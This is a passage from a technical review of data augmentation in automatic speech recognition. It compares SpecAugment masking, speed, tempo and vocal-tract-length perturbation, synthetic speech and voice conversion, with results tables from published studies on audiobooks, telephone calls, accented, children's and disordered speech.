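The right-hand column measures the effect of masking more fairly. For telephone speech, the published figures compare a small network with a larger one that also trained for over three times as many steps. When the network and training schedule stay fixed, the improvement is about a third smaller on Switchboard and about a fifth smaller on CallHome.

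Park and colleagues also removed one operation at a time, using a smaller network and the basic policy. The WER on the harder audiobooks was 10.0% with all three operations, 10.1% without time warping, 10.9% without time masks and 11.0% without frequency masks. Warping was also the slowest operation to compute, and they recommend dropping it first when computing time is short. An unaugmented network of the same design had a WER of 13.4%, so removing either mask still left more than two thirds of the improvement, which shows that the benefits of the two masks overlap a good deal.

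### From over-fitting to under-fitting

A recogniser over-fits when it does much better on its training recordings than on new ones. Park's team tracked the errors during training and found that masking made the networks under-fit instead. The networks did poorly on the training recordings, both with and without masks. The standard remedies for under-fitting are a larger network and longer training.

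Both remedies helped more with masks. For the small LibriSpeech network, doubling the length of the training schedule lowered the WER on the harder audiobooks from 13.4% to 13.3% without augmentation and from 9.2% to 8.3% with the double policy. Enlarging the network then lowered it from 13.3% to 12.9% without masks and from 8.3% to 7.7% with them. The final 6.8% took about 24 days of training. Masking adds almost no computation per example, but only developers with a lot of computing power can get its full benefit.

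Nguyen, Stüker and colleagues (2019) did not see the switch to under-fitting when they trained two kinds of recogniser on the same 300 hours of calls in *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition Training with On-the-Fly Data Augmentation*. Masking slowed training and lowered the loss on held-back data, but the finished models fitted the original training set about as well as unmasked ones. Masking can evidently reduce over-fitting without causing under-fitting. On the full telephone test, it cut WER from 17.4% to 14.1% for a recurrent network and from 16.1% to 14.3% for a Transformer, a design that relates every part of the input directly to every other part. The Transformer may have gained less because it already had an extra regulariser that skips layers at random.

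### Easier and harder test sets

If masking specifically prepared a recogniser for shifted audio, it should remove a larger share of the errors on shifted tests than on familiar ones. The comparison uses shares rather than absolute gains because a harder test has more errors to remove. Two later papers provide comparisons. *Sample-Adaptive Data Augmentation with Progressive Scheduling* (Lu and Li, 2024) trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech with and without ordinary SpecAugment. *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) trained a Google recogniser on short voice searches and tested it on much longer recordings.

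| Training data | Test set | WER without → with masking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, 960 hours | LibriSpeech clean | 4.3% → 3.2% | 26% |
| | LibriSpeech other | 12.9% → 7.7% | 40% |
| Audiobooks, 100 hours | LibriSpeech clean | 9.2% → 8.4% | 9% |
| | LibriSpeech other | 26.8% → 23.3% | 13% |
| Telephone calls, 300 hours | Switchboard | 11.2% → 8.5% | 24% |
| | CallHome | 21.6% → 16.1% | 25% |
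| Voice searches | Voice searches | 4.9% → 4.6% | 6% |
| | Audiobooks in a synthetic voice | 48.6% → 16.5% | 66% |
| | YouTube videos | 67.0% → 52.9% | 21% |

Masking helped more on the harder audiobooks than on the easier ones, but both come from the collection that supplied the training data. CallHome is a better test of natural shift, and masking removed almost the same share of errors there as on calls similar to the training data. Judged on these four test sets alone, SpecAugment looks like a general regulariser with no particular effect on robustness to shift.

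For the voice-search recogniser, by contrast, masking barely changed the error on searches but removed two thirds of the errors on synthetic audiobooks. Chiu and colleagues traced the original failure on audiobooks to over-fitting in the encoder, the part of the network that processes sound. After about 50,000 training steps, the error on searches kept falling while the error on audiobooks began to rise. When they froze the encoder at that point and trained only the part that predicts the next piece of text, the audiobook error ended at 14.0%, compared with 45.1% when they kept training the whole network. Adding random noise to the network's weights also reduced the audiobook error, from 48.6% to 31.3%.

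Freezing the encoder and adding noise to the weights both leave the audio unchanged, so neither can have imitated the longer recordings. Yet freezing worked about as well as masking. Regularisation and robustness to shift are therefore compatible explanations here. The encoder had learned patterns that suited short searches and failed elsewhere, and anything that limited its reliance on them helped most where they caused the most errors.

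The same paper also documents a limit that this implies. A recogniser trained on LibriSpeech had a WER of 3.2% on clean audiobooks and 99.8% on YouTube videos, because it left out nearly every word. The failure was present early in training, before over-fitting could have developed, and regularisation was less effective against it than changing how the recogniser processed the audio. Cutting each video into overlapping 16-second pieces lowered the WER to 33.0%. Most of the remaining errors were words that sounded like the right ones, probably because the recogniser had learned too small a vocabulary from audiobooks.

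### Masks and simulated noise on Google's multi-domain data

In the follow-up study, Park and colleagues tested whether masking still helps with a large and varied training set. They trained a streaming recogniser, which transcribes as the person speaks, on Google's collection of speech from several domains. They compared masking with the room simulator that Google had used for its smart speaker. They left out time warping and used two frequency masks and two time masks of up to 50 columns.

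| Training audio | Search | Search with simulated noise | Synthetic audiobooks | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.7% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Simulated noise and echo | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Frequency masks only | 6.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Frequency and time masks | 6.2% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| 80% masked, 20% simulated | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

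Masking beat the simulator on every test except the noisy searches. That test favours the simulator because the same program produced both its noisy recordings and the simulated training data. But masking alone removed only a tenth of the errors in noise, so it does not replace noisy training audio. Training on a mix of masked copies and noisy copies kept nearly all the benefit of both. Masking the noisy copies worked less well. Compared with simulation alone, it raised errors on searches (6.9%), noisy searches (9.7%) and telephone speech (8.2%), though it lowered them on YouTube (10.8%).

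The row for frequency masks alone contains the best evidence that masking sometimes imitates a shift. Like a telephone line, these masks remove whole bands of frequencies, and they reduced the telephone error by 2.3 points, about three quarters of the total gain from masking. They did not change the error on YouTube, which fell only when the researchers added time masks.

They also tried fitting the time masks to the length of each recording, because a one-second mask hides half of a two-second search and very little of a long video. In their adaptive version, a recording of τ columns gets

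number of time masks = min(20, ⌊p_M · τ⌋), each up to ⌊p_S · τ⌋ columns wide

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down. With both ratios at 0.04, a two-second clip of 200 columns gets eight masks of up to 8 columns, and a ten-second clip gets twenty masks of up to 40. On LibriSpeech this reduced the WER on the harder audiobooks from 6.8% to 6.0%. On the multi-domain data, where lengths vary more and the idea should have helped most, no adaptive policy beat the fixed one.

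Lu and Li adapted the masks to each recording's difficulty instead of its length, giving more masks to recordings on which the recogniser's current loss was low. They also replaced some short stretches of audio with earlier stretches. With 100 hours of training audio, the WER on the harder audiobooks fell from 23.3% with ordinary SpecAugment to 21.5%. Most of this gain depended on first training part of the way with ordinary masks, since using the new method from the start lowered the WER only to 23.1%.

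### Masking each window separately

In older "hybrid" recognisers, a network labels one 10-millisecond frame at a time from a short window around it, and a separate program assembles the labels into words. In *Frame-Level SpecAugment for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hybrid ASR Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted SpecAugment to such a system at Apple. Their version masks up to 15 frequency rows and up to 10 frames in each 41-frame window. Warping keeps the central frame fixed so that it still matches its label.

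With 1,000 hours of Japanese speech to a virtual assistant, applying the masks to whole recordings lowered the WER from 6.45% to 6.13%, and applying them to each window lowered it to 6.01%. Time warping did not lower it further. On narrow-band 8 kHz audio, the masks lowered the error rate from 10.70% to 9.65%, and adding time warping lowered it to 9.31%.

The same pattern was stronger with the full 9,600 hours. The masks alone cut the narrow-band error by only 1.7%, compared with 3.8% on ordinary audio, while masks and warping together cut it by 6.7%. This is odd if masking helps by imitating missing frequencies, since warping does not change frequency. Li and colleagues suggest that warping narrows the mismatch between the two kinds of audio. Alternatively, the network may have over-fitted more to narrow-band recordings, which made up only 5% to 10% of the training data, and so gained more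 from extra variation. The narrow-band test had only eight hours of speech.

Masking helps less as the amount of training data grows. For a Mandarin recogniser trained on 25,000 hours, it reduced the error rate by a relative 1.9% on assistant requests (from 5.25% to 5.15%) and 0.5% on dictation. In Japanese experiments with between 100 and 8,000 hours, masking helped roughly as much as doubling the training data. Masking is still worthwhile at 25,000 hours, because it added less than 5% to the training time.

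### Fine-tuning pretrained recognisers

OpenAI's experience with Whisper fits the view of masking as a regulariser. Radford and colleagues used no augmentation for the first models, because two or three passes over 680,000 hours of audio made over-fitting unlikely. When they later trained a second large model for 2.5 times as many passes, they added SpecAugment and two other regularisers. On speeches from the European Parliament, the WER fell from 7.2% to 7.0% for English and from 20.8% to 18.6% for English with foreign accents. These results don't isolate the effect of masking. The accented score is also a poor guide, since the smallest Whisper model, with a fortieth of the parameters, already had a WER of 18.8%.

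Fine-tuning uses far less audio, so over-fitting becomes a danger again. Ibaraki and Chiang fine-tuned a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 on four languages with between 48 minutes and 5 hours of recordings each. They masked the output of the network's first layers instead of the spectrogram. WER fell in all four languages, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and no other single augmentation they tried was as reliable. The results for English were less consistent. Masking reduced the WER from 24.4% to 18.7% with one hour of training speech and from 6.0% to 5.5% with a hundred hours, but raised it from 10.1% to 10.9% with five hours.

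They also counted which sounds the models got wrong. In Kakabe, a West African language in which pitch distinguishes words, masking reduced the overall error but increased tone errors by 4%. In two of the other languages, errors in palatalisation, the softening of consonants, rose by 7%. Neither increase was statistically significant alone, but the proposed reason is plausible. Listeners can identify a vowel from several cues, while tone depends almost entirely on pitch, so one mask can remove all the evidence for it. The marks for tone and palatalisation were also the rarest in the training data. A linguist studying tone could therefore get a worse transcript even when the word error rate falls.

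Masking can also help some groups of speakers more than others. Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025) used this deliberately in *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, where they fine-tuned a small Whisper model on 28 hours of speech from learners of English. Plain fine-tuning lowered the average WER from 10.2% to 9.2% but raised it by about a fifth for the least proficient group. When they masked only that group's recordings, the average fell to 7.4% and the gap between groups narrowed. The least proficient speakers account for only 2.7% of the words in the collection. If the test set has a similar mix, removing all their errors would lower the average by only about half a percentage point, so most of the improvement must have come from learners whose recordings they did not mask. This again points to regularisation.

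*Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (2025) introduces a method that finds the regions of the spectrogram that carry accent cues and masks those instead of random stripes. Whisper fine-tuned this way did better than with ordinary SpecAugment, especially on accents missing from the training data. Of the masking methods, this one is closest to the targeted augmentation of Gao and colleagues, which randomises only the features that have no lasting connection with the label.

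Masks can also do harm when the training audio is too uniform. In *Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR via LLM-based Text and Phonetic Respelling*, Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Whisper model on 50 hours of computer-generated speech for each of four domains. Standard masks reduced the WER on one set of air traffic control recordings from 47.1% to 44.3% but raised it on Indian court hearings from 17.8% to 21.1%. Smaller masks also raised the WER on the court hearings, to 18.7%. The researchers had frozen Whisper's encoder, so the masks could only change how the decoder turned the encoder's output into text and could not make the encoder more robust.

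### Speech language models

The newest recognisers connect a speech encoder to a large language model, which writes the transcript. Developers often freeze both and train only a small network between them. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes a recogniser of this kind. Its developers added SpecAugment because it improved accuracy, but they do not report its effect separately.

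*Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that has no speech encoder. The researchers feed the spectrogram almost directly into a language model and train it to transcribe conversations and name the speaker of each part. During pretraining, they replaced random spans of 320 milliseconds or longer with average energy plus a little noise. Their score counts a word as wrong if the model gives it to the wrong speaker.

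| Share of audio masked | Error, AMI meetings | Error, telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.27% | 19.08% |
| About 4% | 20.99% | 19.15% |
| About 15% | 20.98% | 18.92% |
| About 48% | 21.56% | 19.78% |

The best setting reduced errors by about 1% in relative terms, and masking nearly half the audio made the model worse than no masking. The model was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of labelled speech and fine-tuned on a similar amount, so the small gain is in line with what Apple found on large training sets.

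## Changing speed, tempo and vocal tract length

Engineers can also stretch a recording in time, frequency or both. Unlike adding noise or masking a spectrogram, this alters the speaker's voice itself.

- Tempo perturbation changes how long the speech lasts but keeps its pitch. A common algorithm cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces and lays them down closer together or further apart, choosing pieces whose waves line up.
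- Vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP), which Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2013, stretches or squeezes the frequency axis of the spectrogram and leaves the timing alone.
- Speed perturbation resamples the waveform, which has the same effect as playing a record at the wrong speed. It changes both duration and frequency.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal x(t) into its frequencies ω, shows why resampling moves the frequencies. Playing the signal at a times its speed gives x(at), and substituting u = at gives

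∫ x(at) e^(−iωt) dt = (1/a) ∫ x(u) e^(−i(ω/a)u) du = (1/a) · X(ω/a)

where X is the transform of the original. Whatever the original had at frequency ω₀ now appears at a·ω₀. Resampling therefore multiplies every frequency by a and divides the duration by a. For a 10-second recording of a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz, a factor of 0.9 has these effects:

| Operation | Duration | Pitch | A resonance at 1,000 Hz |
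|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 11.1 s | 200 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| VTLP | 10 s | 180 Hz | 900 Hz |
| Speed | 11.1 s | 180 Hz | 900 Hz |

Multiplying a frequency by a constant shifts its logarithm by a fixed amount, since log(a·f) = log a + log f. The mel scale is roughly logarithmic, so slowing a recording moves the whole pattern in the spectrogram down by a few rows, much as VTLP does. It also leaves the top rows nearly empty, because at 0.9 times the original speed, sound at 8,000 Hz moves to 7,200 Hz. VTLP usually avoids this gap by applying the full factor only up to a limit, such as 4,800 Hz, and stretching the frequencies above it to fill the rest of the range.

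The names are easy to confuse. For example, *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) describes resampling as a change to timing alone.

### Results on five speech collections

Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, compared changes to speed, tempo and vocal tract length on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. They added copies at factors of 0.9 and 1.1, which tripled the data, and cut training from six passes to two to keep the training time similar. They tested on Switchboard and CallHome calls.

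| Training data | Passes | Switchboard | CallHome | Total WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 6 | 13.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| With tempo copies | 2 | 13.5% | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| With VTLP copies | 2 | 13.1% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| With VTLP and time-warped copies | 2 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 20.1% |
| With speed copies | 2 | 13.1% | 26.1% | 19.7% |
| With speed copies, longer training | 6 | 12.9% | 25.7% | 19.3% |

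Tempo changes helped least, so most of the benefit seems to come from shifting the frequencies. Combining vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) with time warping should have roughly the same effect as changing the speed, yet it did slightly worse than VTLP alone. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore depend on how the software makes the altered copies.

The setup in the last row took three times as much training as the others. Training longer on the original recordings probably would not have helped, though. When Ko and colleagues doubled the number of training passes over Mandarin broadcast news without augmentation, the error rose from 17.5% to 17.6%.

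CallHome has more foreign-accented speech than Switchboard, so comparing results on the two roughly tests whether speed changes help with accents. With similar training time, adding speed-changed copies of the training data removed 5.8% of the errors on CallHome and 4.4% on Switchboard. The difference is small, and the calls also differ in other ways, such as how well the speakers know each other.

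They then tried speed copies, with longer training, on other collections:

| Collection | Training audio | WER without → with speed copies | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALE (Mandarin broadcast news) | 100 hours | 17.51% → 17.16% | 2.0% |
| TED-LIUM (recorded talks) | 118 hours | 17.9% → 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 300 hours | 20.7% → 19.3% | 6.7% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 960 hours | 12.93% → 12.51% | 3.2% |
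| ASpIRE (distant speech) | 5,500 hours | 30.8% → 30.7% | 0.3% |

The gain from changing the speed almost disappeared on ASpIRE, where the training data already included copies with simulated echo. The researchers suggest that the echo had already varied the data enough. Echo changes neither the size of a speaker's vocal tract nor the speaking rate, so if they are right, speed changes work largely as a regulariser. Alternatively, most of the errors on ASpIRE may have come from the speaker's distance from the microphone, which speed changes don't address.

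### Body size and speaking rate

The vocal tract is the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, and its resonances, which phoneticians call formants, shape the sound of each vowel. Anikin, Barreda and Reby (2023), in *A practical guide to calculating vocal tract length and scale-invariant formant patterns*, approximate it as a tube that is closed at one end and open at the other. A tube of length L then has its kth formant at

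Fₖ = (2k − 1) · c / (4L)

where c is the speed of sound. Taking c as 350 metres a second, a 17.5 cm tract has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A factor of 0.9 lowers them to 450, 1,350 and 2,250 Hz, which are the formants of a 19.4 cm tract, and a factor of 1.1 corresponds to a 15.9 cm tract. Adult vocal tracts range from about 13 to 20 cm, according to *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies*, so from this starting point the usual factors cover about half the adult range. The same paper cites an estimate that tract length accounts for up to 18% of the variation in formants, second only to which sound the person is making.

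Speaking rate also affects current recognisers. *PAREDA* (2026) tested Whisper on discussions among researchers with several accents. Playing the audio 1.5 times faster raised the error rate from 18.2% to 26.0% for Australian speakers and from 9.6% to 14.8% for Indian speakers. This speed-up is artificial and much larger than the factors usually used in training, so the results do not measure how many errors naturally fast speech causes.

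Resampling changes pitch and speaking rate together, although the two vary separately in people. To make adult speech resemble children's, *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) raised the pitch by 20% and slowed the speaking rate by 20%. No single speed factor can do both, because resampling raises the pitch only by speeding up the recording. *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (2025) points out that speed perturbation also leaves the relative durations of the sounds in an utterance unchanged, whereas a person who slows down may lengthen some sounds more than others or add pauses.

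### Why rescaling does not produce an accent

Multiplying every formant by the same factor preserves the ratios between them, and listeners identify a vowel mainly by these ratios. A moderately rescaled "heed" therefore still sounds like "heed", spoken by a larger or smaller person. The transcript remains correct, but the accent doesn't change either.

An accent changes particular vowels in particular directions. In *General Northern English*, Strycharczuk, López-Ibáñez and colleagues (2020) measured the vowels of 105 people from five cities in the north of England, all reading the same story. Leeds speakers had a lower first formant in the vowel of "kit" than speakers from the other cities, and a higher one in the vowel of "north". A factor below 1 lowers both formants and a factor above 1 raises both, so no factor can turn another city's vowels into those of Leeds.

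Their method also gives a more general test. Before comparing accents, they standardised each speaker's formants by subtracting that speaker's mean m and dividing by the standard deviation s:

z = (F − m) / s

If every formant is a times higher, m and s are a times higher too, and the factor cancels:

(aF − am) / (as) = (F − m) / s

A speaker and a rescaled copy of that speaker therefore have exactly the same standardised values. Using only these values, a classifier could still tell Liverpool speakers from those of the other four cities with 82% accuracy, and Newcastle speakers with 71%, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy for Sheffield was only 55%, but many of the speakers were university graduates, whose accents tend to differ less between regions. The information that identified the Liverpool and Newcastle accents must be unaffected by rescaling.

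The study covered only vowels. Consonants differ too. *Accent Vector* (2026) gives the example of Hindi speakers who pronounce "very" as "wery", which can cause recognition errors. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) changed 19% of the speech sounds to generate Indian English with synthetic voices and 35% to generate Korean English, and it treated rhythm and intonation separately. A speed change alters none of those sounds, keeps the stress on the same syllables and preserves the shape of the rise and fall in pitch.

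These features seem to cause recognition errors. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) cites work by Graham and Roll that links Whisper's errors on accented English to the vowels and prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) of the speaker's first language.

### Rescaling speech that is already accented

Speed changes can still help with accents when the original recordings are accented, because each altered copy adds a different-sounding voice with the same accent. In *Data Augmentation Improves Recognition of Foreign Accented Speech*, Fukuda, Fernandez and colleagues (2018) altered recordings of English spoken with Latin American and Asian accents. Speed changes helped most, then changes to the voice source and vocal tract, then added noise. Their best strategies reduced errors by up to 30% relative to training on the accented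 recordings alone.

*Exploring Data Augmentation in Bias Mitigation Against Non-Native-Accented Speech* (Zhang, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) lets readers compare speed-changed copies of recordings with real accented speech. The researchers started with 690 hours of native Dutch speech from the Netherlands and Flanders, then added smaller amounts from the Flemish collection that also supplied the test data. Most of the non-native speakers in that collection had French as their first language.

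| Training data | WER, native read speech | WER, non-native read speech |
|---|---|---|
| 690 hours of native speech | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| + 11.4 hours of native speech from the test collection | 7.2% | 25.4% |
| + 8.8 hours of non-native speech from the test collection | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| + both | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| + both, and speed copies of the native speech | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| + both, and speed copies of the non-native speech | 5.7% | 9.4% |

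Adding native recordings from the test collection halved the non-native error, so accent had little to do with much of the original error. Adding non-native recordings halved it again, to 12.5%, despite totalling fewer hours. Speed copies reduced it by only another 1.0 to 1.6 points, and copies of the accented speech helped more than copies of the native speech. Shifting the pitch of the non-native speech worked about as well as changing its speed, with a WER of 9.3%. The test had at most a dozen non-native speakers, so the differences between augmentations are uncertain, but the effect of real accented speech is much larger. Zhang and colleagues did not try speed copies without any accented recordings, which would have been the most direct test of whether rescaling helps with an unfamiliar accent.

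### Children and older people

These operations should help most with children's speech, since children have shorter vocal tracts than adults. Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024), in *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a small Whisper model on 133 hours of conversations between children and a virtual science tutor. Fine-tuning alone cut the WER from 13.4% to 9.3%. Adding speed-changed copies lowered it to 8.9%, VTLP to 9.0% and pitch changes to 8.8%. SpecAugment, which doesn't imitate children's voices, reached 9.0%. On a second set of recordings, VTLP and pitch changes slightly raised the WER, from 8.4% to 8.6%.

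Combining SpecAugment with any of the other methods did not improve results further. The researchers suggest that Whisper's original training had already made it robust to some of these variations.

An older system gained more in *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition* (2021), where varying the pitch of the training speech reduced the error on children's read speech from 6.84% to 5.85%. Without any children's speech for adaptation, the error was 59.7%, so real recordings again mattered far more than augmentation. Children's size is only part of what makes their speech hard to recognise. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) models the errors as depending on age, gender, pronunciation skill, background noise and the difficulty of the vocabulary.

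Older people tend to speak more slowly and pause more, and their voices can be hoarse. In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper on speech from people aged 70 and over. Adding copies of the recordings at changed speeds lowered the WER from 4.1% to 3.9% in English and from 11.6% to 10.7% in Korean. SpecAugment did better in both languages, at 3.6% and 10.1%. The English test had only 299 utterances, so the 0.2-point gain in English probably comes from a few words.

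### Speech disorders

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which nervous system damage impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. Recordings of dysarthric speech are scarce, so researchers often substitute healthy speech that they have slowed down or sped up. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026), which uses vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) and changes to pitch and timing, acknowledges that such operations only widen the range of training examples and do not reproduce the mechanisms or error patterns of disordered speech.

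Li, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Inclusive ASR* that this can be a poor substitute. They fine-tuned MMS, a multilingual recogniser, on healthy Spanish, Italian and Tamil speech, with and without speed-changed or tempo-changed copies at factors from 0.75 to 1.25. They then tested it on separate words and on sentences from healthy and dysarthric speakers. Across these six tests, speed-changed copies reduced the share of wrong characters in two and raised it in four, while tempo-changed copies reduced it in one and raised it in five. For Italian sentences, speed-changed copies raised the error for healthy speakers from 18.4% to 31.8% but lowered it for mildly dysarthric speakers from 62.8% to 57.9%.

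The copies did not sound dysarthric either. On a scale from 1 (definitely healthy) to 4 (definitely dysarthric), native listeners gave them average scores between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 for real dysarthric speech. There were only two listeners per language, but an automatic classifier also classified the copies much as it did the unaltered recordings.

Surgery for oral cancer can change the shape of the mouth, which might make rescaling more suitable. In *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*, Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Whisper model on speech from Dutch patients, holding out each of eleven patients in turn for testing. The average WER was 19.6% without augmentation, 19.8% with VTLP copies of the patients' speech and 19.5% with healthy speech resampled to 0.9 times its speed. Adding the healthy speech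 without resampling raised the WER to 20.9%, whether or not its tempo was slowed. Synthetic speech was the only addition that clearly helped this model, reducing the WER to 17.3%, possibly because it also introduced new sentences.

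## Synthetic and converted voices as training data

Speech generators can in principle change both the words and the accent in training data, whereas rescaling a recording changes neither. Text-to-speech (TTS) generates speech from any sentence in a chosen voice, which suits it to shifts in vocabulary and domain. Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking in a real recording, and accent conversion changes how that person pronounces the words. Both kinds of conversion can help with unfamiliar speakers and accents, but they add no vocabulary because they keep the original sentence.

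### From text to a labelled recording

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Recognition with Augmented Synthesized Speech*, describe a TTS pipeline from Google whose main steps recur in later work:

1. The researchers choose the text, which can be existing transcripts or new sentences.
2. They choose a voice. A separate network turns a sample of a person's speech into 256 numbers that describe how that person sounds.
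3. The synthesiser turns the text and those numbers into a mel spectrogram, and a second network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform.
4. A recogniser transcribes the result. If its WER against the intended text is above 20%, the program discards the recording. This step removed 10% to 20% of the audiobook sentences, mostly long ones that the synthesiser had cut short or ended with babble.
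5. The remaining audio joins the real training data, with the input text as its transcript.

Rosenberg and colleagues made a synthetic copy of all 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and varied only the voices:

| Voices in the synthetic copy | WER, clean | WER, other |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic copy | 4.77% | 13.89% |
| The original reader of each sentence | 4.84% | 14.75% |
| Another reader from the training set | 4.58% | 13.78% |
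| Random numbers instead of a real person's | 4.92% | 14.91% |
| A single high-quality voice | 13.55% | 24.84% |

The single voice came from a better synthesiser than the others, yet training on it nearly tripled the error on clean audiobooks. The best choice removed only 4% of the errors there and under 1% on the harder set.

New sentences helped about as much as new voices. Adding 600,000 sentences generated by a language model trained on the LibriSpeech transcripts lowered the WER to 4.55% and 13.64%. With 1.1 million, it was 4.70% and 13.58%. To find out how much the right text could help, the researchers also synthesised the test sentences, and the WER fell to 3.2% and 11.8%. Training on test sentences would invalidate an ordinary test, but a company that knows roughly what its customers will say can get some of the same benefit. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Using Synthetic Audio to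 Improve the Recognition of Out-of-Vocabulary Words*, use TTS in this way to teach a recogniser trending words and new names.

Rosenberg's team also tried a second domain, 76 hours of short sentences read aloud in varied recording conditions. Adding 400,000 synthetic sentences in the style of that collection cut the WER from 32.9% to 30.7%, about as much as adding 960 hours of real audiobooks (30.9%). The synthesiser was trained on the same 76 hours. A synthesiser trained on audiobooks lowered the WER only to 32.0%, so the sound of the synthetic speech mattered as well as its wording.

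### Synthetic speech in place of 360 real hours

Gains are larger when real speech is scarce. In *You Do Not Need More Data*, Laptev, Korostik and colleagues (2020) trained a recogniser and a synthesiser on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They then synthesised speech from the transcripts of another 360 hours and compared this with two ways of using the real recordings. All these results use a separate language model.

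| Added to 100 hours of real speech | WER, clean | WER, other |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| 360 hours of synthetic speech | 4.3% | 13.5% |
| 360 real hours, transcribed by the first recogniser | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 360 real hours with correct transcripts | 3.5% | 9.1% |

Synthetic speech achieved 77% of the improvement that came from correctly transcribed recordings on clean audiobooks, but only 44% on the harder set. Laptev and colleagues attribute the gap to accent. LibriSpeech's creators had sorted speakers by how accurately a recogniser trained mostly on North American English transcribed them, so the synthesiser, which learned from the clean part, leaned towards that accent and supplied new sentences more successfully than unfamiliar ways of speaking.

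### From one voice to another

Baas and Kamper (2021), in *Voice Conversion Can Improve ASR in Very Low-Resource Settings*, built a voice converter for languages with only minutes of transcribed speech. A pretrained network represents the source recording as 512 numbers every 10 milliseconds. A content encoder normalises these numbers and replaces each set with the nearest of 100 typical patterns, which removes many of the characteristics of the speaker's voice. A style encoder compresses a recording of someone else into a single vector. A decoder turns the content and style into a spectrogram, which a vocoder converts to sound. During training, both encoders receive the same recording, and the system learns to reconstruct it.

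Reducing speech to 100 patterns also loses some of the words. A recogniser had a WER of 5.7% on the original English recordings and 20.6% on the converted ones. For Afrikaans, which the converter had not been trained on, the WER rose from 6.3% to 32.5%.

The converter nevertheless helped when Baas and Kamper added ten minutes of converted speech to just ten minutes of real speech. WER fell from 52.3% to 48.9% in Afrikaans, from 68.9% to 65.9% in Setswana and from 63.2% to 56.5% in isiXhosa. It fell much further in Sepedi, from 92.6% to 52.8%, though the model without converted speech had barely learned to transcribe. Adding 50 converted minutes instead of ten gave a higher WER than no augmentation in all four languages.

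In English the benefit disappeared as the real data grew. Adding an equal amount of converted speech reduced the WER from 47.7% to 43.8% with ten minutes of real speech, but raised it from 30.4% to 32.7% with one hour and from 13.4% to 13.5% with ten hours. The researchers suspect that the larger sets already had enough speakers, so the converted copies mainly added unclear speech. *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* found no benefit from converting recordings to new voices, which is consistent with this explanation because even its smallest training set had 50 hours of speech from 2,457 people.

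### Choosing sentences, voices and generators

The same 2025 study got more from new text. Its recogniser had a WER of 46.3% after training on 50 hours of Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Adding 50 hours of TTS lowered it to 43.4% with sentences already in the training set, 42.8% with random new ones and 41.5% with selected new ones. The selection program repeatedly added whichever sentence most reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence

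KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) is the share of the sound pair c in the growing training set and Q(c) is its share in the whole collection. The divergence is zero when the two match.

Adding 100 hours of selected synthetic speech to 50 real hours gave a WER of 39.9%, slightly better than the 40.8% from 100 real hours alone. This does not show that synthetic speech can fully replace the other 50 hours of recordings, because the synthesiser had itself learned from 231 hours of Common Voice, far more real speech than the recogniser received.

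Newer generators can clone a voice from one short clip. Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, cloned 80 children from each of two collections, using a clip of about four seconds per child. In one collection children tell stories from pictures, and in the other they talk with a science tutor. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Whisper model:

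| Fine-tuning data | WER, stories | WER, science tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Synthetic stories | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| Real stories | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Real and synthetic stories | 9.2% | 20.6% |
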